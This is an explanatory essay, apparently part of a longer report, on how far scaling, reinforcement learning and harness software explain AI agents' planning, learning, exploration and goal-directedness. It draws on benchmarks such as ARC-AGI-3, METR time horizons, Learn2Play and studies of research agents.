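Hanna and Ameisen tested whether the "accountant" feature favours "an" directly because the two words tend to go together, which would not require planning. They boosted the planning features while holding all the others fixed. This made the effect much weaker, so most of it must pass through those other features. A model might also treat "an accountant" as a single long word, but that explanation is less plausible for "there is 1 dog left".

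Looking further ahead was much harder. The team gave the models 985 first lines of rhyming couplets. The 14-billion-parameter model found a proper rhyme about 60 per cent of the time, or about 80 per cent if matching vowels counted as rhymes. But it usually wrote most of the second line without preparing for the rhyme, and retrieved the sound it had to match from the first line only near the end.

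Hanna and Ameisen then changed the features for that sound. The larger models switched to the new rhyme up to about 40 per cent of the time, which is evidence of forward planning. If the model also planned backward, the words leading up to the rhyme should have changed to make it easier to reach. They did change, but the model was no more likely to reach the new rhyme from its altered line than from the original.

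The team found some hints of local planning. A few features represented a particular word slightly later in the text, such as "night". When the team boosted these features in ordinary prose, larger models were more likely to write a phrase that led up to the word, such as "in the night". But such features appeared in only a small minority of couplets, and the results depended on how strongly the team boosted them.

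Gurnee and colleagues report a clearer example from a Claude model. After the line "The soldier marched into the night", the model had already selected "fight" as its rhyme at the start of the second line, and would have ended that line with "coming fight". When the team replaced "fight" with "light", the model wrote "morning light", so the change also affected the word before the rhyme. This fits the idea that planning improves with scale, but Anthropic doesn't publish the sizes of its models, and Claude's training differs from Qwen's in other ways.

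Hanna and Ameisen think models acquire planning piece by piece, with separate mechanisms for separate tasks. They also suggest why pretraining might encourage so little planning. If a model wrongly predicts "a" where the text has "an", the training program gives it the correct "an" before it predicts the next word, so it never has to finish a sentence it began badly. In reinforcement learning, the model has to continue from its own choices, so it may be under more pressure to plan. If so, planning would support the broad claim about scaling more than the strict one.

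Choosing "an" before "accountant" shows that training on prediction can produce a representation of a later word that affects the model's choice of an earlier one. It doesn't show that the model compares the consequences of several actions, as it would need to when deciding which boiler part to order.

### Modules by design

Engineers can also build the divisions in. In a mixture of experts, some layers contain several smaller networks, called experts, and a router that chooses between them for each token. The output is

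$$y = \sum_i g_i(x)\,E_i(x),$$

where $x$ is the layer's input, $E_i(x)$ is the output of expert $i$, and $g_i(x)$ is the weight the router gives that expert. Most of the weights are zero, so most experts do no work on a given token. In Mixtral, a model from the French company Mistral AI, the router picks two of eight experts in each layer. Each token uses about 13 billion of the model's 47 billion parameters.

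The name "expert" is misleading. Albert Jiang and colleagues at Mistral examined Mixtral in 2024 and found no obvious division by topic, with papers on biology and philosophy going to much the same experts. The router seemed to respond more to the form of the text, such as the indentation in computer code. Developers adopted the design mainly because it saves computation, and they often train the router to spread tokens evenly, which doesn't favour specialisation by subject. The six models that Han and colleagues studied had no built-in experts, yet their neurons divided into more recognisable groups.

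Designers can choose more humanlike divisions. Han and colleagues cite Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners, a 2026 system whose experts have specialisms modelled on the brain's networks. Its reasoning was about as good as before, and it was easier to interpret and steer. These are good reasons to build modules, but they aren't evidence that a capable system needs them.

A gentler method is to encourage neighbouring units to behave alike and see which clusters form. AlKhamissi, Mehrer and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model*, found clusters for language, demanding problems and thinking about other minds. The last was weak, with a selectivity of 0.15 on a scale where 0 means no preference. If the responses follow bell curves of equal width, a story about a false belief would produce a stronger response than a control story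 only about 54 per cent of the time. The study didn't test the effect of disabling a cluster, so these units may respond to a subject without contributing much to how the model processes it.

### What better tests would have to show

To test the effect of scale, researchers would need to train models of several sizes with the same design and data, and repeat the removals on each one before any later training. The strict claim predicts that the separation between domains will appear with pretraining alone and that larger models will plan further ahead. Researchers would have to measure each planning ability separately, since one of the two that Huang and colleagues studied didn't improve with size.

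To test whether parts interact, researchers would have to disrupt the connections between them as well as the parts themselves. Han and colleagues mention a detective story in which the reader has to work out both a suspect's motive and the path of a bullet. If social and physical reasoning are parts that exchange information, blocking the route between them should leave the model able to answer each question separately but unable to name the culprit. If the model could still name the culprit, that would suggest that the researchers had blocked the wrong route or that the parts don't work together in this way.

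A similar test for planning would have to cover many actions. Hanna and Ameisen suggest tracing the causes of a high-level decision, such as why a model made a certain suggestion, but they know of little work that does this. With a boiler-repair agent, a researcher could find the internal representation of the goal "restore the pressure" and replace it with "drain the system". If the agent plans, it should then look for the drain valve instead of the filling valve, and if the drain valve is stuck, it should look for another way to let the water out. If only the agent's final report changed, the representation would control what the agent says about the job but not guide its actions.

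## How much of an AI agent's skill comes from the model, the training and the surrounding software?

An AI agent's skill at repairing a program or winning a game comes partly from a pretrained model, partly from the reinforcement learning that followed, and partly from the surrounding software, or harness. On the strict reading, "scaling alone" explains this skill only if most of it comes from pretraining, while the broad reading also counts reinforcement learning. People set all the tasks in the evidence below, so it concerns skill at pursuing goals supplied by someone else.

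### One turn of the cycle

Suppose someone asks an agent to find out why a program prints the wrong date on invoices. The agent works in a cycle:

1. The harness assembles the context, which contains the request, a list of tools and a record of what has happened so far.
2. The model reads the context and writes some reasoning, followed by a tool call, such as a request to run the program's tests.
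3. The harness checks that the call is well formed and permitted, then runs it.
4. The harness adds the result, perhaps an error message, to the record and starts again. The cycle ends when the model gives a final answer or the harness reaches its limit on steps.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, write the model's part in this as

$$a_t \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid c(s_t)).$$

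Here $s_t$ is everything the agent has stored by step $t$, and $c$ is the rule the harness uses to select the model's input. The model, $\pi_\theta$, assigns a probability to each possible action, and $a_t$ is the action it produces. Training sets the model's parameters, $\theta$. Engineers write $c$, the tools, the permissions and the rules for retrying after an error. The model therefore learns through training to run the tests and to infer the faulty line of code from an error message. The harness determines whether that message is still in the model's input forty steps later.

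Recovering from errors and staying coherent over a long task depend on both the harness and the model. Zhang and colleagues attribute these abilities to the harness, because the model's only memory of the task is what the harness supplies. But when the harness passes on an error message, the model still has to interpret it. Both also contribute when the harness prompts the model to summarise a record that has grown too long. An engineer has decided when to summarise, but the model's training determines what the summary keeps.

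### Games without instructions

In March 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation, which François Chollet co-founded, released a set of games that require a player to seek information and plan. In these games, described in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. The player isn't told what the controls do or what counts as winning, and has to work out both by experimenting and then find a way to reach the goal. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols. The foundation kept a game only if at least two of ten members of the public finished it on their first encounter.

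The score for each level depends on how many moves the system needs, $a$, compared with a typical successful person, $h$:

$$S = \min\left(1.15,\ \frac{h}{a}\right)^2.$$

A system that takes twice as many moves as a person scores 25 per cent on that level. Later levels count for more, so in a game with five levels the first is worth one fifteenth of the total and the last is worth a third. The best frontier model at the release, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50 per cent in the revised figures of April 2026. A system would score about the same if it finished only the first level of every game and took three to four times as many moves as a person.

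In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 with one harness and 99.9 per cent with another, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The lower score came from the Standard harness, which is the same for every provider and lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. The higher score came from the Provider Adapter, which uses OpenAI's own methods of managing context to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves and to condense long conversations, a technique called compaction.

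OpenAI had already tried these two features on an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders explain in OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. The model could therefore see the moves still on record but not the reasoning behind them.

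| | Standard harness | Reasoning kept, with compaction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, 25 public games | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, semi-private games | 7.8% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra, semi-private games | 62.7% | 99.9% |

The semi-private games, which the foundation uses for official scores, are harder than the public ones, so Sol's missing score would probably be below 38.3 per cent. If so, replacing Sol with Astra adds 55 points on the Standard harness and more than 61 with the extra features. Adding the features raises Astra's score by 37 points and Sol's by at most about 30. In this comparison, changing the model raises the score more than changing the harness, whichever is changed first. The estimate is rough, because OpenAI ran the Sol test itself and its software may differ from the adapter that ARC Prize used.

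Neither feature gives the model advice about the games. The 37-point difference mostly measures how much Astra's score falls when it loses its earlier thinking, and it shows that a good memory system can raise scores a lot without being intelligent itself. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 96.7 per cent in the adapter even with its reasoning effort set to "none", 34 points above its best result on the Standard harness. But the model keeps what it learned in training at this setting, so the result doesn't mean that the software solved the games.

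The rise from 0.50 to 62.7 per cent on the Standard harness comes from the models, if "models" loosely includes their size, data and reinforcement learning, as well as any hidden software that a company runs on its own servers. Practice on similar games could also have contributed. The foundation suspects that this happened with its earlier benchmarks, because Google's Gemini 3 used their colour code though no one had mentioned it. Scores on the Standard harness therefore can't be used to distinguish the strict reading of scaling from the broad one.

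Agents can score much higher with harnesses built for these games, but the results are harder to interpret. *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026) reports that Sol reached 85.1 per cent on the public games in a harness that gave it a memory and let it write a world model as a program. The agent had to predict the outcome of each batch of moves, which tested its model of the game. The foundation warns against treating scores on the public games as progress, because a program that replays people's moves gets 100 per cent. It also found that specialised harnesses may not transfer. One from Duke University raised Opus 4.6 from 0.0 to 97.1 per cent on a variant of one game but left it at 0.0 on another.

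With the adapter, Astra needed fewer moves than the median successful person on 96 per cent of levels. ARC Prize calls this meaningful progress but does not claim that Astra is AGI, because the games follow fixed rules and have fixed goals.

### Why studies of coding agents disagree

Zhang and colleagues think the harness often matters more than the model. They ran three models in three harnesses on 100 programming problems, twice each. The simplest harness could not retry after an error, while the fullest checked each step and could return to an earlier state. Changing the harness moved the success rate by 8.5 to 13 percentage points, while changing the model moved it by only 2.5 to 5. On average, the variance between harnesses was 7.8 times that between models.

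That ratio is weak evidence about models in general, because the team chose three models that were close together on a public leaderboard and three deliberately different harnesses. That selection makes the choice of model seem less important. Zhang and colleagues do restrict their claim to models of similar ability. They also count six reversals in the ranking of pairs of models, but three of these depend on a lead of half a point, which is one success in 200 attempts.

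The model appears to account for more of an agent's skill when different generations are compared. The survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) reports that, in one harness, replacing Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude Opus 4 raised success on a standard set of programming problems from 49.0 to 73.2 per cent. The older model scored between 33.6 and 53.6 per cent, depending on the harness. For Opus 4 and its successor Opus 4.5, the range was only 73.2 to 77.6 per cent, and a harness of about 100 lines of code came within a point of the best score. Better models may need less help from the harness, though scores near the top of a test also have less room to differ.

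*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* found that the harness, or surrounding software, changed the amount of text a model used per solved task by a factor of up to 40, but changed its success rate by no more than 8 percentage points. In customer-service tasks, by contrast, *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) found that GPT-4o's success rate differed by 27 percentage points between two ways of prompting it to act, or four of the 15 tasks in each test.

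Gundlach, Brown and colleagues analysed a leaderboard with 18 models and found that, after adjusting for cost, harnesses (the software surrounding a model) explained more of the differences in performance than models did. They describe this analysis as a first pass. Most of the harnesses appeared on only one benchmark, so it is hard to tell a good harness from an easy test. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) reports the same difficulty in its own data.

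### Longer tasks

METR's time horizons show how quickly agents have improved at long tasks. A model's horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human takes to do it, at which the model has a 50% success rate. In a talk that AI Engineer summarises, METR's Becker put the horizon at about 4 minutes for Claude 3 Opus and 15 minutes for OpenAI's o1-preview. METR later estimated 2 hours 42 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and, in a January 2026 note, 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5.

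The last figure has a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, and METR has too few long tasks to measure stronger models accurately. A five-hour horizon describes how much human work the agent can replace, not how long it can work alone. The agent usually finishes in much less than five hours. An agent that fails half the time also needs someone to check its work.

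Harnesses probably explain little of this growth. METR (2026) tested Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex, the elaborate harnesses that the models' developers sell, and neither model did better than it had in METR's own simpler harnesses. That leaves pretraining and reinforcement learning, but we can't tell from the time horizons how much each contributed.

### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

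Reinforcement learning might teach a model to solve problems it could never solve before, or it might make the model more reliable at problems it could already solve occasionally. To tell these apart, researchers give the model many attempts, before and after training. If it solves a problem with probability $p$ on each attempt, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k.$$

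Suppose an untrained model solves each of two problems 2 per cent of the time. Training raises its success rate on the first problem to 90 per cent but lowers it on the second to zero. With one attempt at each problem, the average success rate rises from 2 to 45 per cent. With 100 attempts at each, where one success is enough, the average falls from 87 to 50 per cent, because the untrained model will probably solve both problems and the trained model can solve only one.

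Real models have shown this pattern in mathematics. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025), models trained with reinforcement learning solved more problems than their base models when given few attempts, but the base models solved more when given tens or hundreds. On this evidence, the training mostly brings out abilities the model gained in pretraining, and loses some of them. *The Invisible Leash* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about the usual reinforcement learning methods. It also argues that reinforcement learning is unlikely to produce advanced reasoning in a model like GPT-2, which suggests that much depends on pretraining.

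One objection is that a model with hundreds of attempts can reach the right answer by bad reasoning. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) counts an attempt only if its reasoning is also correct, and reports that by this measure training helps however many attempts the models get. Another is that ordinary training gives a model no reward on problems slightly too hard for it to solve. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that a curriculum can overcome this. Even so, the survey *Rethinking Agentic Reinforcement Learning In Large Language Models* (2026) describes the limits of base models as "largely unbreached".

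In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) asked whether the results in mathematics also apply to agents that use tools. To name the nationality of a film's director, for example, an agent must first search for the director and then use that name in a second search. It can't do this through repeated attempts limited to one search each. The team trained one copy of a seven-billion-parameter model with reinforcement learning on 200 search problems, and another to imitate expert solutions to the same problems. The table shows how many of 100 problems each model solved at least once in 64 attempts, with up to five rounds of searching.

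| Problems | Original model | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, without searching | 84 | 89 | 84 |
| Two independent searches | 82 | 85 | 86 |
| Second search depends on the first | 77 | 73 | 81 |

The numbers are too small to establish Zhai and colleagues' conclusion that reinforcement learning expanded what the agent could do on the last kind of problem. The trained model solved five problems that the original never solved and failed one that the original had solved, and a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about one time in five. Failing all 64 attempts also doesn't prove that a problem is out of reach, since a model that succeeds once in a hundred attempts will do so more than half the time. The evidence for an advantage over imitation is stronger, because reinforcement learning solved nine problems that imitation did not,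 while imitation solved only one that reinforcement learning did not.

The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of pretraining, because the original model had already been trained to follow instructions. Zhai and colleagues say reinforcement learning worked by making some of the model's existing strategies more common, mainly those for using what it found.

For an agent, though, greater reliability can amount to a new ability, because a small gain at each step makes a long task much more likely to succeed. A householder can't let an agent order the wrong boiler part sixty times before it orders the right one. This favours the broad reading of scaling, since pretraining may give a model the necessary skills but leave them too unreliable to use. The foundation's experience with the first ARC benchmark also supports this reading. Larger pretrained models kept doing badly on it, and progress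 came with models that reason at length before answering.

### Must the parts of an agent be inside it?

Xing, Deng and Hou (2026), in *Critique of Agent Model*, object to making agents out of harnesses. They call a system agentic if its competence comes from workflows that engineers built around it, and agentive if its abilities come from its own internal organisation. They think genuine agency requires a system to contain its own structures for goals, identity, decision-making, self-regulation and learning. In a passage that Downes (2026) quotes, they say the agent should learn continuously, updating its own parameters from real experience and from experience it simulates. They propose an architecture that has all five structures and includes a separately trained world model.

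The distinction matters for predicting what a system will do in an unfamiliar situation, because competence that engineers prepared in advance may not carry over. An agent that follows an engineer's checklist for refunding customers may fail as soon as a customer asks for something else. Similarly, the specialised harness that did so well on one ARC game had no effect on another.

But these structures could be outside the model. In 1998 the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers described Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes everything he needs to know in a notebook. When Otto wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address, much as another person would recall it. Clark and Chalmers argued that the notebook is part of Otto's mind because he always has it with him, trusts it, and uses it as others use memory. By the same reasoning, files that an agent writes and regularly consults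 could be part of the agent. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers increasingly move abilities out of the model's parameters and into the software around it. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) treats agency as something to study in the whole system of agents, people and environment.

Critics of Clark and Chalmers reply that using something doesn't make it part of you, since a carpenter's hammer isn't part of the carpenter. Whether or not they are right, Otto's case supports some harnesses better than others, because he wrote his notebook himself. In one ARC Prize test, Astra could run code, and for a maze game it wrote its own programs to find routes, predict the guards' movements and check those predictions against the screen. Astra came up with the plan in these programs, even though they were outside the model. A checklist written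 by an engineer is more like a notebook of instructions that someone else wrote for Otto.

The boundary between the model and the surrounding software also moves. People first got models to reason step by step by prompting them, and OpenAI later trained models to do it themselves. The foundation expects the most general ideas from harnesses to move into models too. If a developer trains a model to write its own summaries, that structure becomes part of the model, though the agent may behave exactly as before. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) avoids the problem by defining agentic systems by what they do, which is to pursue goals autonomously over long periods in open environments that no task-specific model fully describes. That is a better basis for a test, although it doesn't settle how much of an agent's skill comes from each part.

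### An experiment that could divide the credit

Researchers would have to vary model size, training and harness independently to measure how much each contributes to an agent's skill. They could pretrain models of three sizes on the same text and make three versions of each: one with pretraining alone, one also trained to imitate successful attempts, and one trained with reinforcement learning. Each of the nine models would run in three harnesses, which are a bare loop, a loop that preserves the model's notes and reasoning, and one that also checks for errors. Every combination would attempt the same unfamiliar tasks several times, with the same limits on moves and cost.

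*MedicalHarness* (2026) describes a smaller design of this kind, in which every model runs in every harness. The design splits the variation in scores into parts due to the model, the harness, the interaction between them, and differences between repeated runs. The interaction measures whether a harness helps some models more than others. Some invented success rates show why the interaction matters.

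| | Bare loop | Loop with memory |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining alone | 5% | 10% |
| With reinforcement learning | 20% | 65% |

Memory adds 5 points to the first model and 45 to the second, which was trained to use it. Training accounts for 54 per cent of the variation here, the harness for 28 per cent and the interaction between them for 18 per cent. *MedicalHarness* includes the interaction in the harness's share, which would raise that share to 46 per cent. Including it in training's share instead would raise that share to 72 per cent. Neither choice is wrong, because the 45-point gain required both the memory and a model that could use it.

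The shares would also depend on the range of models, as they did for Zhang and colleagues, so reporting what a tenfold increase in size adds in each condition would be more informative. Reinforcement learning also has to take place in some harness. Gundlach and colleagues speculate that Anthropic may train Claude inside Claude Code, which could make both look better together than when paired with other models or harnesses. The final tests should therefore include harnesses that none of the models was trained in.

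If the strict reading of scaling is right, the largest models should do well in the bare loop with pretraining alone, and further training should add little. On the broad reading, reinforcement learning should add a lot, and the elaborate harness should matter less as models grow. If the harness helped just as much at every model size, part of the agent's skill would still be due to its engineers, even with the largest models. Small models would be the cheapest to test, but they might all score close to zero on hard tasks, which would hide whatever the harnesses contribute.

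## Do current AI agents learn from experience and choose their own goals?

AI agents have improved quickly at long tasks, but people choose the tasks. A heating technician, by contrast, could decide to become a teacher. Choosing a goal goes beyond the four marks of active intelligence, which only require a system to keep one. Researchers have tested agents on learning, seeking information and pursuing goals, and the results for the three are quite different.

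### Where an agent can keep a lesson

An agent built on a language model can remember things in three ways, according to *Agentic Large Language Models*. Developers can train the model further, which changes its weights (another name for its parameters). The harness can keep a record of past events in a long context. Or it can save notes in an external memory and retrieve them later. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a test of agents in professional work, covers all three with one formula:

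$$(\theta_{n+1}, s_{n+1}) = U_n(\theta_n, s_n, e_n).$$

$\theta_n$ stands for the model's weights, $s_n$ for whatever the harness has stored, $e_n$ for new experience, and $U_n$ for the rule that turns experience into changes. Suppose an agent orders a boiler valve that is too large. Training on the mistake would change $\theta_n$. Writing "this boiler takes the smaller valve" in a file would change $s_n$, and so would carrying the whole correspondence with the supplier over into the next task. A note is easy to write and easy for people to check, but it helps only if the harness shows it to the model at the right moment. Changing the weights avoids that dependence on the harness, though it may also alter behaviour unrelated to valves.

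### Learning strange rules

An agent that improves at a familiar task may only be recalling what it read in pretraining. *Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) therefore tests agents on 20 invented text games with hidden and often perverse rules. In one, stealing a colleague's lunch helps the player get promoted, but hard work doesn't. With their weights fixed, agents played each game five times, or ten times for the five hardest, and repeated the whole series three times from scratch.

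The table shows the learning gain, which is the average score in the last two or three attempts minus the average in the first two or three. All the games are scored on a common scale.

| Way of keeping experience between attempts | Kimi K3 | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | +0.3 | −5.1 |
| Complete records of earlier attempts | +16.9 | +11.4 |
| Written reflections on each attempt | +14.8 | +11.6 |
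| Reusable reasoning lessons | +8.3 | +12.3 |
| A guiding prompt, revised between attempts | +1.8 | +9.4 |
| Procedures from successful attempts only | +4.8 | +0.7 |
| OpenCode, a general coding harness | +17.1 | +21.3 |

Agents without a memory didn't improve, so the gains in the other rows must come mostly from experience. This is good evidence that an agent can learn without any change to its weights. Li and colleagues also conclude that complete records can work better than summaries. That holds for Kimi K3, but with Opus 5 the records did no better than two kinds of summary. Their explanation for why summaries sometimes fail is plausible. In a game about making gems, one agent tried a combination of ingredients that failed, and its revised prompt then ruled out many others, including one that would have worked.

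In half the games, the characters or the layout changed at each attempt while the rule stayed the same. Li and colleagues found that Opus 5 gained 3.5 points per attempt in these games, compared with 4.1 in versions where nothing changed. The weaker Claude Sonnet 5 gained 2.2, compared with 4.9. In the office game, Opus 5 applied what it had learned about earlier bosses to new ones, but Sonnet 5 tested each new boss's preferences again. Some agents kept choosing dishes by their position on a menu after the menu had changed.

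*Learning on the Job* (2026) reports that agents with fixed weights learned from the feedback their ordinary work produced, and that the lessons, stored as text, also helped other models. A company could therefore replace its model without losing those lessons.

Professional work is harder. *Continual Learning Exam* has 120 tasks, each a series of five assignments for someone in a particular job, and the agent must pass each assignment to reach the next. The best system, Opus 5 in Claude Code, passed 47.7 per cent of the assignments and completed 23.3 per cent of the series, even though it could revise each failed submission once after feedback. These figures understate how often it passed the assignments it reached, because those it never reached also count as not passed. An agent with a steady 75 per cent chance of passing each assignment it reached would pass 46 per cent of all assignments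 and complete 24 per cent of the series.

The scores also mix learning with ordinary skill. An agent may fail the fourth assignment because it has forgotten something from the first, or because the fourth is hard. Testers can start a series partway through, so they could separate these causes by comparing an agent that had done the earlier assignments with a copy that hadn't.

### How quickly do people learn the same games?

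Li and colleagues report that the best people reached a higher peak score than any agent, 84.3 against 81.8 for Opus 5 in Claude Code. The human figure takes the best score among 21 to 30 students separately for each game. The top five students on each game averaged 75.1, and the average for all students can't be higher than that, so the agent did better than the average student.

The best students varied their actions more from one attempt to the next than agents did. After a worse attempt, they set a new personal best on the next one 33 per cent of the time, compared with 22 per cent for agents. *Experience-Sensitive Game Learning* (2026) also found that the gains of agents designed to improve themselves were "noisier and less durable" than people's.

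*Reason to Play* (2026) counted how many steps players needed to win a level for the first time. In most games, the best reasoning models solved nearly as many levels as people, in a comparable number of steps. Programs that learned by reinforcement learning typically needed ten to a hundred times as many steps. Size also helped. The smallest Qwen model tested solved 50 per cent of the levels, and the largest solved 80 per cent.

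This supports the view that pretraining prepares a model to learn quickly, but the count leaves out what the players already knew, which Chollet's measure of intelligence would include. Language models have learned from a large part of everything people have written. People also bring years of experience to a new game, but they have read far less. The results therefore show that models can learn a new game as quickly as people, but not that they need as little experience overall.

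### What changing the weights can destroy

Notes and records are limited because a context eventually fills up and some skills are hard to put into words. Changing the weights avoids both problems, but a network may lose earlier knowledge when it learns something new. Researchers have known about this problem, called catastrophic forgetting, since 1989. Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026) warn in *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* that even small later updates can damage a model's earlier training, including its safety training. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) lists earlier studies, including one that found a drop of about 2 per cent on a broad test of knowledge and another that found a drop of about 10 per cent. The second study also found that forgetting got worse as models grew.

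How much a model forgets depends on how it learns. Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, compared reinforcement learning with training on examples of correct answers. Reinforcement learning caused less forgetting in both of the model families they tested, while performance on the new task was as good or better. *RL's Razor* (2025) found the same and reports that the amount of forgetting follows from how far training moves the model's answers on the new task. The measure for each input is

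$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_0 \,\|\, \pi) = \sum_y \pi_0(y)\,\ln\frac{\pi_0(y)}{\pi(y)},$$

where $\pi_0(y)$ and $\pi(y)$ are the probabilities of answer $y$ before and after training. Some invented numbers show why the two kinds of training differ. Suppose a model can solve a problem correctly by method A or method B, and the person who wrote the training examples always used B.

| Answer | Before training | After reinforcement learning | After imitating the examples |
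|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, by method A | 60% | 66% | 1% |
| Correct, by method B | 30% | 33% | 98% |
| Wrong | 10% | 1% | 1% |
| **Distance from the original model** | **–** | **0.14** | **2.33** |

Both trained models are right 99 per cent of the time, but imitation has changed the model much more. Reinforcement learning rewards both methods, so it mostly preserves the model's existing behaviour. The reduction in forgetting comes more from the training data than from the reward. Chen and colleagues attribute it to training on the model's own outputs, and *RL's Razor* found that imitating examples chosen to stay as close as possible to the original model caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning.

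The most encouraging result comes from *Simple Recipe Works* (2026), in which robot-control models learned one task after another by reinforcement learning and forgot little. This required several conditions, including a large pretrained network, and forgetting returned when the researchers removed any one of them. The result weakens the old objection that a big network can't keep learning. But people still picked the tasks and supplied the rewards in these experiments, whereas an agent at work would often have to judge for itself whether it had done well.

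Sutton thinks real intelligence requires a system that keeps learning from its own experience. One way to test his doubts about language models is to give an unfamiliar job to a model with fixed weights and a good memory system. If the model kept improving for months, about as fast as a new employee, that would be evidence against his doubts. If the notes it saved stopped helping after a few weeks while a copy that updated its weights kept improving, the broad case for scaling would be weaker, because the usual training and harness would be missing something needed for continued improvement.

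### Do agents look for what they don't know?

A system may learn well from the evidence it has but do little to get more. In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025) asked eight models to build towers from blocks of unknown height. A model could measure a block any number of times, but each reading had a typical error of 10 per cent. For a block 8 centimetres high, the typical error is 0.8 centimetres for one reading and 0.2 centimetres for the average of 16.

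Models took many readings when their only task was to estimate a block's height, but every model took significantly fewer when it needed the heights to build a tower. The length of the text didn't explain the difference. Most models then built worse towers than they could have. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take several readings, and started building anyway.

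These tests date from early 2025, and several of the models were older, but a newer study supports the same conclusion. *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (2026) compared models with 46 people, who each played 100 short games that required gathering information and drawing conclusions from it. Models that reasoned at length matched or beat people at drawing conclusions but were worse at choosing what information to gather.

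Agents in Li's games often stopped exploring once something worked fairly well. After several failures in the gem game, one Opus 5 agent decided that more valuable gems were impossible and kept making the ones it knew. But agents could also be more persistent than people. In a game about auditing a model, successful agents wrote programs to work out the hidden rules and then checked their predictions, while some students tested less and less as the game went on. Current agents can clearly experiment without specific instructions, but they often lack a good sense of when they have seen enough.

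### Six days of open-ended research

Research requires the same over a much longer period. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two papers and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. One question was about controlling the personas of language models, and the other was about detecting when new data differ from the data a model was trained on. The papers were unpublished, so the agents couldn't have found the answers online. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on the language model, and access to processors for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers, after months of work on the same questions, then reviewed the agents' results as if for a leading conference.

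The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. People fixed one bug in the harness, and later extended the deadline and asked for clearer writing. But the authors rejected both papers, giving them 2 and 1 on a scale from 1 to 6. One author said his agent made "a huge leap" by concluding that no useful signal existed after a few had failed.

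Both agents began with sensible ideas, similar to the authors' own, but dropped the ambitious ones too soon. The instructions called for a long period of exploration. The agent working on personas planned to spend 36 to 48 hours comparing three methods but chose one after five. Both agents finished with more than half of their language-model budget unspent. They could consult an AI reviewer, and whenever it rejected a draft, they added caveats and narrowed their claims instead of rethinking the experiments.

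Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written both. The reviewers may also have preferred their own approach. Still, a third run with GPT-5.6 Sol in a different harness showed nearly all the same failures. Kirgis and colleagues disagree among themselves about whether the agents lacked creativity, lacked judgement, or got stuck on an early idea.

Each agent also did only one project, so it had no chance to learn from its rejection. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) proposes to measure this kind of learning by giving agents a series of machine-learning projects and checking whether earlier projects change what the agents try later.

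Stronger models have appeared since, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to test some of them. If scaling in the broad sense is enough, these models should explore for longer and return to abandoned ideas when the evidence calls for it. If they only finish the engineering faster, that would suggest something is missing from their training or design. A run that produced a paper the original authors would accept would be equally strong evidence against the view that such judgement needs a different architecture.

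### Ability and effort

An agent that fails at a task may be unable to do it or may not be trying very hard. Everitt and colleagues define goal-directedness in a way that separates these:

$$\text{GD} = \frac{\text{actual result} - \text{result of acting at random}}{\text{best result with the agent's abilities} - \text{result of acting at random}}.$$

Researchers estimate a model's best possible result from how well it does each part of the task separately. Suppose random choices produce a tower of 15 centimetres on average, and the model should be able to build one of 18, based on how accurately it measures blocks when that is its only job. If it builds one of 17, it gains two of the possible three centimetres, so its goal-directedness is 2/3. A less accurate model scores 1 if it builds the tallest tower its abilities allow, even if that tower is shorter.

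Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to 1, and the models kept roughly the same order across four kinds of task. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped somewhat. The test measures only how hard a model works towards the goal in its instructions, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean that the model has no goals. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may have trained it to keep its answers short, and it could be pursuing that goal at the expense of the tower.

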